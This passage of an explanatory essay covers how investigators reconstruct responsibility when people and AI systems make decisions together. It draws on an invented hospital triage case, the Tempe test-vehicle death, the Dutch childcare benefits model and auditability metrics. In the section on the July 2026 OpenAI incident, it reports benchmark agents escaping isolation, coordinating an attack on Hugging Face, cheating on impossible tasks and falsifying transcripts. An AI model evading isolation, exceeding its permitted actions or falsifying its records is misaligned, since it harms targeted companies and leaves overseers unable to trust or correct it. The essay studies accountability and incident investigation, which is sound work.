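# Reconstructing who was responsible for decisions made by people and AI systems together

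## What a responsibility chain is and why it is hard to reconstruct

A responsibility chain is the linked account of who or what contributed to a decision, and under whose authority, from the first input to the final effect. Investigators, courts and managers try to reconstruct one after something has gone wrong. This has always been difficult in large organisations, and it has become harder as hospitals, banks and public bodies have placed AI systems at several points between the first piece of information and the person who signs off on the decision.

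A decision pipeline is the sequence of systems and people that information and recommendations pass through before a decision takes effect. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) include the inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its later effects, and they count choices made while designing a system as well as those made while running it. A handoff is a point in the pipeline where one person or system passes information, a recommendation or a task to another. The word has a second sense in some of the literature, including *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, where it means the replacement of one kind of component by another, as when AI takes over the labelling of images from people.

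### An invented hospital case

In this invented case, a family doctor refers a patient to a hospital in a letter that mentions a symptom that ought to worry a specialist. A language model (software that generates text) summarises the letter and leaves the symptom out. A second model, bought from an outside vendor, gives the summary an urgency score of 0.22. The hospital treats scores of 0.30 and above as urgent, a threshold that a hospital committee had earlier raised from 0.25. The triage nurse, who sorts referrals by urgency, accepts the label "routine". A consultant, a senior hospital doctor, signs the whole batch of referrals. The booking system assigns a date 14 weeks away, and the patient is diagnosed late.

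The pipeline here runs from the family doctor to the booking system, with five handoffs on the way. The responsibility chain includes more people. The committee never saw this letter, but its threshold helped to sort it. Whoever chose the vendor and whoever wrote the language model's instructions may also have influenced the sorting. "Chain" is a slight simplification, since several of these contributions were made outside the sequence of handoffs.

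### Four senses of "responsible"

People asked who was responsible for the late diagnosis may understand the question in four different ways. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these meanings with a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: having caused the outcome, having held a duty, being morally answerable, and being legally liable.

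Causing an outcome is the widest sense of being responsible for it. Porter and colleagues ask only that someone or something was *a* cause, not the sole or main one, so software or a storm can qualify. The everyday test is whether the outcome would have happened without the act in question. In the hospital case, applying that test to the committee's change of threshold requires the score that a complete summary would have had, and nobody ran one. The actual summary had a symptom missing and scored 0.22. The change looks irrelevant if judged by that score, which is below both the old threshold of 0.25 and the new one.

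| Score of a complete summary | Effect of the missing symptom | Effect of the raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or more | Turned "urgent" into "routine" | None |
| From 0.25 to just under 0.30 | Enough for "routine" even at the old threshold | Enough for "routine" even with a complete summary |
| Below 0.25 | None | None |

In the middle row, neither the omission nor the threshold change counts as a cause under the but-for test, because correcting the summary or restoring the old threshold alone would leave the label at "routine". Doing both would change it to "urgent". In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) counts an act as a cause in such cases if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. By this test, both the omission and the threshold change are causes. Porter and colleagues reach a similar result by asking whether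 an act was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome.

A role brings tasks, and for people and institutions it also brings moral and legal duties. In Porter and colleagues' scheme, software can have tasks but no duties. They add that a duty an organisation assigns should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not clash with the holder's other duties. If hospital policy required the nurse to check every summary against the original letter, but the rota left forty seconds for each referral, the nurse would still hold the duty, but the hospital would have assigned it badly because the nurse would not have enough time to carry it out.

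A person is morally answerable for an outcome, meaning that others may fairly ask them for reasons, if they helped cause it, could in practice have done otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To be blameworthy, they must also have failed in a duty or in the care that people owe each other. The consultant signed voluntarily, but whether they could have foreseen the harm depends partly on whether anyone had warned the doctors that the summaries sometimes left out symptoms.

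Legal liability has its own tests, which vary by country and kind of claim. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, the patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The defendant has to be a person or an organisation. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that clarifies how the law applies to new technology, drafted its statement on AI harms on the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the final version concluded that English law can largely handle such harms without a special liability regime. A claimant still needs evidence to prove breach and causation.

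A party can easily be responsible in one sense but not in another. The vendor may have helped to cause the delay without breaching any obligation. Porter and colleagues treat causing an outcome as necessary but not sufficient for either liability or moral answerability. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, allow an exception for liability, because the law can hold one party vicariously responsible for something it did not help to cause. The usual example is an employer who answers for an employee's wrong.

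### The problem of many hands

Thompson's 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* described what he called the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. People usually respond by blaming the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both answers distort the idea of responsibility. He would instead ask what each person caused, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

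Thompson also rejects an excuse that comes naturally in large organisations: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excuses the consultant who signed the batch, it also excuses every other consultant who might have signed it, and then nobody is responsible. But he admits that even after investigators have found every individual mistake, the mistakes may add up to much less than the harm. In the hospital case, a nurse accepted a default and a committee moved a number by 0.05, and both actions seem minor compared with a late diagnosis.

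Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, describes the four levels at which she found it. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the development decisions. Within a company, separate groups build separate modules, often on top of code from elsewhere. The finished system depends on other systems. Hardware can also fail, either on its own or where it interacts with the code. The most visible cause of a mishap may therefore be far removed from anyone who made a decision. In the hospital, the most visible cause is the booking system, which processed its inputs correctly.

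### What AI adds

Ryan and colleagues note that a machine-learning component may keep adapting after deployment, and a vendor can replace a hosted model without the customer changing anything. In the invented case, the patient waits 14 weeks for an appointment. By the time anyone asks why, the version that wrote the summary may no longer be available, and running the letter through the current version would test a different model.

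Knowledge of the models is also spread across several companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that uses an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' products work together, so that it stays hidden until someone uses the system. Suppliers, in turn, do not know how customers will use what they sell. Singh and colleagues describe the same problem with data, which people usually lose track of once it crosses a technical or organisational boundary, no longer knowing where it goes or what happens to it.

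Engineers may not think it is their job to fill the gap. *Dislocated accountabilities in the “AI supply chain”* (Widder and Nafus, 2023) reports interviews with 27 AI engineers, many of whom did not see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as within their power or their responsibility to address. Twenty-seven interviews cannot establish how common this attitude is, but they show how it can arise without bad faith, since each engineer was assembling modules that other people had made.

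Reviewers also face outputs that they cannot usefully inspect. The nurse could read the summary, but reading it could not reveal a symptom it left out. The score of 0.22 came with no reasons. Asking a language model to explain itself does not solve this because, as Reed and colleagues warn, the model will produce a plausible explanation that may not be true. An investigator can use such an explanation as a lead but can hardly rely on it as an account of how the model reached its output.

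A system can also cause harm without any single part failing. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that harm from AI agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools over many steps) can come from the interaction of a model, its tools and its settings. The simpler hospital pipeline can fail in this way too. The scoring model may have correctly scored the text it received, and the summariser may have met its advertised accuracy. Cooper and colleagues point out that meeting the advertised accuracy gives developers an easy defence. If they advertise 94 per cent accuracy for a model that detects skin cancer, and the model achieves it, they can call every wrong answer an expected one.

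Reconstructing the chain is hard but not impossible. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through reused models as a technical problem that engineers can address, and much of the difficulty described above arises because people didn't keep information they once had.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with the rules and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened from the evidence and judging it. A hospital can send in excellent auditors and still learn little if its systems didn't preserve enough evidence.

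Accountability also has a social side. Cooper and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that an actor is accountable *to* a forum, which can demand explanations, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. The consultant's forum might be the patient, the hospital's own review or a court, and each would want different information from the same file.

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. In one of their examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log includes B's call but not A's instruction, so an auditor would find that B made the call but not that A started the task. They report that records of agent systems often lack approvals and handoffs of this kind. Their claim about auditability is convincing for fair attribution but less so for compensation,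 because the law sometimes imposes liability without fault, and a patient can sometimes be paid before the full story is known.

### What a reviewer cannot yet answer

Suppose the hospital has kept the referral letter, the score, the label, the signature and the appointment date. That is enough to show that a delay occurred. A reviewer would still want to know:

- Did the language model receive the whole letter, or had a page gone missing in scanning?
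- Which version of the language model wrote the summary, under what instructions, and does that version still exist?
- What would the vendor's model have scored if the summary had included the symptom?
- Why did the committee raise the threshold, who approved the change, and did they know that the scores came from summaries and not from letters?
- What was on the nurse's screen? Could the nurse open the original letter from there, and did that happen?
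- How many referrals were in the consultant's batch, and did the signature mean "I have reviewed these" or only "release these for booking"?
- Did the patient or the family doctor ring during the 14 weeks to say that things were getting worse, and who took the call?
- Would an earlier appointment have led to an earlier diagnosis?

The vendor has some of the answers, and the committee's minutes may contain others. The nurse may remember what was on the screen, but that memory is now months old, and the nurse knows the outcome. The last question is a medical one that can't be settled from logs.

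### Learning and holding to account

The hospital could learn from a record of all this and change the pipeline, or someone could use the record to hold people and organisations to account. Both uses need the facts, but they put different pressures on the people who supply them.

Safety investigators tend to put learning first. NHS England guidance advises them not to use the word "cause", because it is associated with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues, who cite this guidance, think the worry can go too far, since causing something is only one of the conditions for blame. Ryan and colleagues support a "just culture", in which staff report incidents openly without fear of blame, partly because the person nearest the outcome is easily blamed for everyone else's part in it.

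Thompson argues that the report on the attacks of 11 September 2001 was a poor guide to reform because it avoided individual blame. The commission stated that it did not aim to assign such blame, and one of its co-chairs later gave a more political reason, that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson quotes the report's account of the management failure, "Information was not shared…analysis was not pooled", and asks who failed to share the information and who should have pooled the analysis. Without an answer, nobody can tell which office to redesign. He thinks reformers need not publish names, but they must know who made which decisions to distinguish a person's error from a fault in the structure.

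His evidence comes from three large public inquiries, and he calls his readings of them illustrative sketches. We can learn a good deal from them about the harm vague findings do, but much less about what witnesses hold back when they expect blame, which is the danger a hospital has to worry about. If the nurse had typed "summary looks thin, no time to open the letter" beside the referral, that note would be the most useful line in the file for anyone trying to fix the pipeline. In a disciplinary hearing it would be an admission, so unless law or policy protects such notes, the next nurse won't write one.

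## What past investigations could and could not reconstruct

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates transport accidents but does not assign fault or liability, and a statute bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. In 2018 it investigated a death in Tempe, Arizona, and could time much of what happened to a tenth of a second. Investigators of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had to rely largely on scattered office documents. Three researchers who studied an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 had more text than they could read.

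### The test-vehicle death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had written the driving software and decided how it should behave in an emergency. Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic braking and had given Uber a way to switch it off during automated driving. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software couldn't handle a situation, and supervisors were responsible for checking on her. The state had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before the company tested self-driving cars on public roads.

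For the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators combined the driving software's data with video of the road and the operator, the log of the tablet she used to report events, phone and employment records, and interviews. Much of this evidence came from Uber, whose conduct was in question. But the car's factory-fitted modules had recorded some of the same movements, and investigators found the two sets of data agreed.

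They could follow the software's treatment of the pedestrian almost from moment to moment:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and travelling along the left lane, alternating |
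| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new classification | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

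Each time the software relabeled an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently, and it relied on the operator to step in. The software gave her no warning when the delay began. By the time it ended, the hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the designers had not let the software brake hard just to reduce the impact. A reviewer with only the last two rows of the table would know that the car had failed to stop, but could use the full record to trace that failure to specific choices that engineers had made long before the trip.

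Investigators needed several sources to work out what the operator had been doing. Video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and had been attending to the tablet. But the tablet's log contained no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and the video showed her putting a phone in the console, out of the camera's view, before she set off. Records that the police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58.

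Investigators could even estimate what would have happened otherwise, which isn't possible for the invented hospital because nobody has scored a complete summary. The NTSB used braking tests and sight lines to estimate that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash. Volvo simulated how its braking system, which was disabled during the crash, would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash with a standard car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

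The findings on Uber's management concern decisions from months earlier. The group had no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, leaving one person to watch the road and record events. Its cameras could have shown the operator using a phone, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

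Nobody knows how rare the checks were, because Uber recorded a spot-check only when it found an infraction. Those 18 operators could have been identified in 20 checks or in 2,000.

Investigators also had no drug test results for the operator. Uber's policy required a test after the crash, but the company did not do one, and the police examiner who saw her at the scene found no grounds for one. Because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had begun before she took the wheel. They also could not tell whether the pedestrian had not noticed the car, had misjudged its speed or had expected it to brake. The dashboard video was misleading because it made the road look much darker than it did to the investigators who went there at the same time of night.

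The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to deal with automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails) as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient supervision. This ranking calls for some caution because the evidence was uneven. A camera recorded where the operator was looking, but the reason for removing the second operator comes from Uber's own later statement that the change let it run more test vehicles. This can make the person on camera look more responsible than the people who made decisions in a meeting. The NTSB resisted this to a fair extent, making far more findings about the company than about the operator.

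### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. As a result, some families fell into debt and others lost their homes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the risk model that the authority used from 2013 to choose which applications to check. Amnesty also blames harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and officials who ignored warnings for a great deal of harm.

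About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), the State Secretary for Finance explained how the model selected cases for manual review. Staff had built it from indicators such as income, number of children and distance to the nursery, and from thousands of past applications that colleagues had judged correct or incorrect. Every month, before the benefits office made payments, the model scored each draft decision from 0 to 1 for the risk of error. The average score was 0.05. An automatic filter removed cases that would have disrupted other work, such as the handling of complaints, and the riskiest of the remaining cases went to manual reviewers.

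The number of families the office sent to reviewers each month depended on how many the reviewers could handle. The hospital has a fixed threshold of 0.30, but the office's effective threshold changed with staffing. An investigator who wanted to know why the office had selected a particular family would therefore need that family's score, the other families' scores and the reviewers' capacity that month.

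The reviewers did not know why they had received a case or what score it had been given. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the applicant for documents if something looked wrong. Amnesty International argues that the civil servants' lack of access to the information behind the score obstructed accountability. Hiding the score has some merit, because a reviewer who sees 0.9 may go looking for faults. Hiding the reasons is harder to defend, because it prevents reviewers from objecting to bad ones.

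The childcare model included an indicator for Dutch nationality and gave applicants who weren't Dutch nationals a higher risk score. Staff had added the indicator partly because of a recent fraud case involving Bulgarians, and partly because in their experience applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The deputy ombudsman questioned it in 2013. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens opened an investigation after a tip in April 2017 that the office might be processing applicants' dual nationality. It reported in July 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The office had already dropped the indicator in October 2018, on the ground that it no longer predicted much.

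The sources disagree about how the model changed over time. It learned from the reviewers' verdicts on the cases it had selected, and Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop" in which the model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. The Ministerie van Financiën reports nearly the opposite, that the nationality indicator counted for less as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Reviewers also judged some randomly chosen applications, which would have weakened any loop. To decide between the two accounts, an investigator would want each version of the model and the examples used to train it.

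Some of the verdicts were unsound. The State Secretary admitted that the office had wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents, or when they did and the office failed to register them properly. Reviewed cases became examples for the model, so it may have learned from some correct applications that were marked incorrect because documents were lost.

The State Secretary sent parliament more than seventy documents about the model, mostly work instructions and descriptions of data sources. Staff had not kept most of these in central archives, so the State Secretary could not promise that the set was complete. The surviving evidence shows that people with low incomes, single parents and people without Dutch nationality had a disproportionate share of the 1,000 highest childcare scores. The State Secretary said this was partly because low earners receive the largest benefits,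 but could not rule out bias.

Much less is clear about individual families. Amnesty International found that parents never received meaningful information about their own results, so they could not contest them. Accounts differ even on what happened to a family's payments after it was selected. Amnesty, citing the data protection authority, writes that the office immediately suspended them. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, parents who already received the benefit kept their existing amount and waited only for the increase they had requested, while new applicants sometimes waited several months. Payment records for the selected families could settle this.

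According to Amnesty International, a parliamentary inquiry found that the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. This requirement, which no log of scores would have contained, gave the authority a reason to keep recovering money whether or not an accusation was sound.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures hacking skill. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI afterwards let in three outsiders, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

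Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the trouble began with faulty tasks. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the way the task demanded, and agents stuck on such a task looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on shared infrastructure, where they could notice one another. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

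The agents then assigned work to each other. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that came originally from a single coordinating agent. The investigators note that agents may have interpreted such messages as instructions. No person had put the coordinator in charge, so a complete list of handoffs would show which agent assigned each task, but not whether it had the authority to do so.

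Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning traces, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not fetch it from OpenAI's systems themselves. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They corrected some of their ideas after receiving a much larger set for the third visit. For instance, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a phase in one of the agents' projects, but learned that it was an agent's name.

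To find out how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of that activity. A hospital could use the same method by picking 100 appointments at random and counting how many it can trace back to the original letter. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out subtler ones.

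Three people could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 of computing credits for free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but are not confident that they would have. They argue, surely correctly, that nobody could have covered so much material in the time without AI. But like the triage nurse, they could not see what the summaries they read had left out.

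OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had added. The questions covered the models and their instructions, what the agents did and why, how they cooperated and hid their actions, and whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach extended. The investigators also couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't put it back in the same situation with one thing changed. OpenAI said the model was closed to its own researchers too.

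OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some context about the research model's training and use. The investigators stated that, apart from redactions they had flagged, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot verify this.

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent". They took no payment apart from the credits, and they stress that OpenAI answered questions openly, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back to address gaps they had reported. They also say they felt pressure because their work might discourage companies from admitting outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

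Critics mostly praised the researchers and objected to OpenAI's terms. They argued that an investigation should not be called independent if the company under investigation sets its scope, can redact the report and decides whether to invite the same people next time. They also thought the team was far too small. They considered it unacceptable to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol because the method would fail if models were covering for one another. Some wanted investigators to have access like the NTSB's, required by law if necessary. METR itself has called for independent investigation of the most serious incidents, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

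The critics' case is strongest on the questions the investigators could not ask. The investigators had nearly all the data on what happened on the message board and had tested how complete it was. But they could not say whether better safeguards would have stopped the agents sooner, because OpenAI's safeguards were out of scope.

### What the missing evidence had in common

In all three cases, investigators learned more about the events than about the earlier decisions that shaped them. In Tempe, they could time a change of label to a tenth of a second, but they relied on Uber's explanation of why it had removed the second operator. The State Secretary's account of why staff had added the nationality indicator came eight years later. Someone reviewing the hospital case may also find it much easier to learn when the nurse accepted the label than why the committee raised the threshold.

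More logging would have closed only some of the gaps. Uber needed to record spot-checks even when they found nothing. The Dutch office had written the documents but had not archived them properly. At OpenAI, the research model still existed, but the investigators did not have permission to use it.

A missing record can also have more than one explanation. If Uber had no infraction on file, a supervisor might have watched the video and seen nothing wrong, or nobody might have watched it. If a document was missing from a Dutch file, the parent might not have sent it or the office might have lost it, and the office corrected the benefit either way. A gap in an agent's transcript could come from a routine system reset or from interference, and tamper-evident records would help reviewers tell which. If the hospital's log has no entry for the nurse opening the original letter, the nurse may never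 have opened it, or the system may not record when anyone opens a letter. A reviewer needs to find out which before asking the nurse to explain.

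## Deciding what the record must be able to answer

Organisations can prevent many gaps like these if they decide what to record before anything goes wrong. The people who run a decision pipeline first map it, marking the handoffs and other points where the outcome could change. They then write down what a reviewer would ask at each point and choose which fields to record. If they start instead from what the software already logs, they may miss the human choices around it. People often don't think to record those choices, which Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call "unwitting opacity" in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*.

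### From the map to the fields

Cobbe and colleagues divide a decision process into four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them. They take this wide view from English administrative law, in which judges usually ask whether a public body reached its decision properly, not whether the decision was right. On the hospital's map, the commissioning stage would include choosing the vendor, which happened long before the patient's letter arrived.

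The map should show what people actually do, which tends to differ from the instructions in the manual. One way to find out is to follow a single referral through the hospital and ask each person what is on their screen. For data that leaves the hospital, *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) suggests recording at least which organisation used whose service and where the response went next. Even a record this coarse can help a reviewer work out which organisation to question.

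The five handoffs in the hospital case are easy to mark, but other points where the outcome could have changed are easier to overlook: the scanning of the letter, the committee's vote on the threshold, the nurse's chance to open the original, and any phone call during the 14 weeks. The map should also include chances that nobody took, because a reviewer will ask about them.

Patients, regulators and courts will ask different questions, so Cobbe and colleagues advise organisations to work out, at each stage, who would owe an explanation to whom.

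Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes ten questions for any decision that turns an open matter into a status people act on, such as "accepted" or "released". He worries that later readers give such words too much weight. "Routine" is a good example. The consultant may take it to mean that someone read the letter and found nothing alarming, when it may mean only that a score fell below 0.30. Adapted to the hospital, the ten questions look like this:

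| Question | Answer for the "routine" grade |
|---|---|
| Who claimed what? | The triage software proposed "routine" |
| Why did the matter need a decision? | A score cannot settle how urgent a patient is |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The summary and the score of 0.22, and perhaps the letter |
| Who or what decided? | The triage nurse |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | The 0.30 threshold, with the date it took effect |
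| What status resulted, where and for how long? | Routine, for this referral, until the appointment |
| What does the status not establish? | That a clinician has read the letter |
| What must stay true for the status to hold? | The summary is complete and the patient gets no worse |
| Can anyone repeat the decision? | The scoring, if the same model version survives, but not the nurse's judgement |
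| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | A named contact for the family doctor, and the grounds for a second look |

Brandes keeps a question if, without its answer, a reader could no longer explain the status, see its limits, repeat the decision or challenge it. He also compared the list with the format in which online platforms report content restrictions to a public European Union database. The format had room for full answers to four questions and partial answers to two, but no place for answers to the other four, including how to challenge the decision. This is a modest test because he did the comparison alone and had seen the format before he wrote the questions.

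The questions determine which fields the record needs, and the hospital should consider deleting any field that doesn't help answer one. Answering "What was on the nurse's screen?", for example, requires a saved copy of the display or a list of what it contained. The hospital should also write down the questions that no log can answer, such as what the nurse understood.

A filled-in form can still be useless. Brandes made 164 defective copies of three invented records, each with one fault, and checked them against a schema, a template that software uses to check a record's structure. The schema rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113, including copies in which he had emptied a field that held an answer. It also accepted a record with no claim, rule, scope, limits or route of challenge. Stricter software could catch blanks, but a reader must judge whether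 an answer is specific enough to use, and establishing whether it is true requires evidence from outside the record.

### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues list five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They had AI agents in mind, but the conditions apply to the hospital with little change.

An action is recoverable if the record has enough detail for someone to reconstruct it. Lifecycle coverage is about the phases around those actions, such as retries, fallbacks and approvals. In one example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the new version. If the log includes only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way round the rule. Counting phases can mislead, because a record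 that includes nine phases out of ten may be missing one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also measure the size of the gap.

A policy is checkable if a reviewer can tell from the record whether it was followed. Responsibility is attributable if a reviewer can trace an action from whoever carried it out back to the person who started or authorised it. Evidence integrity means that the record is protected against unnoticed changes. The other four conditions depend on it, because even a complete account is worth little if anyone could have rewritten it.

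Three of their measures are simple fractions:

- Action coverage is the number of relevant actions with any entry in the record, divided by the number of relevant actions that took place.
- Record fidelity applies only to actions with an entry. For each, it is the share of the fields needed for reconstruction that the record contains, and the final figure is the average of those shares.
- Attribution completeness is the number of relevant actions that a reviewer can trace all the way back to an authorising person, divided by all the relevant actions.

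Suppose the hospital treats six actions as relevant and needs four fields for each. A clinician acting within their own role counts as the authorising person.

| Action | Logged? | Fields kept | What is missing | Traceable to an authorising person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor refers the patient | Yes | 4 of 4 | Nothing | Yes |
| Language model summarises the letter | No | None | The whole entry | No |
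| Vendor's model scores the summary | Yes | 2 of 4 | Text scored, model version | No |
| Nurse accepts "routine" | Yes | 3 of 4 | What the screen displayed | Yes |
| Consultant signs the batch | Yes | 3 of 4 | Size of the batch | Yes |
| Booking system assigns a date | Yes | 3 of 4 | Link to the signature | No |

Action coverage is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Record fidelity is the average of 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, which is 0.75. Attribution completeness is 3/6, because only the three actions that people carried out are traceable.

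Coverage of 83 per cent could falsely reassure a hospital manager, because the one unlogged action is the summary that left out the symptom, and coverage counts it the same as the booking. Both figures also depend on which actions the hospital chooses to count. If it added the committee's change of threshold, which is absent from the patient's log, coverage would fall to 5/7 and attribution completeness to 3/7. The hospital cannot calculate either figure from the log alone, because the denominator includes actions missing from the log. It needs the map or a second source to count them.

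### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

Suppose hospital policy requires the nurse to open the original letter before accepting a routine grade. To check this for one referral, a reviewer needs to know the grade, when the nurse accepted it, and when the nurse opened the letter, if at all. If the hospital's systems don't record when letters are opened, the reviewer can't tell whether the nurse complied for this or any other referral, no matter how much else the log contains.

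Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. A rule has a set of required fields, which certain steps in the process could supply. If the combined record of those steps lacks even one required field, the result of checking the rule is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". The proof takes only a few lines because deciding the rule requires every field in the set.

They admit that this is not a deep result. It depends mostly on what "required" means, and in practice a reviewer can sometimes infer missing information from other records. For example, if the hospital scanned the letter at three o'clock and the nurse accepted the grade at two, the nurse can't have opened the scan first. Still, the proposition gives designers a useful check. Before the first patient arrives, they can list the required fields for each rule the hospital expects to enforce and see whether any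 system records them.

The method works only for rules that software can check mechanically, such as "The nurse must open the letter." If that rule replaces "The nurse must consider the letter carefully," which software can't check, a hurried nurse can comply by opening the letter and closing it without considering what it says.

A review can continue even when a rule is undecidable. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm for logs that are incomplete and grow over time. It checks as much of a policy as the current log allows and outputs the rest for someone to check when more information arrives. In the hospital, the rest might be a request for one afternoon's access records.

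### "Did not happen" and "was not recorded"

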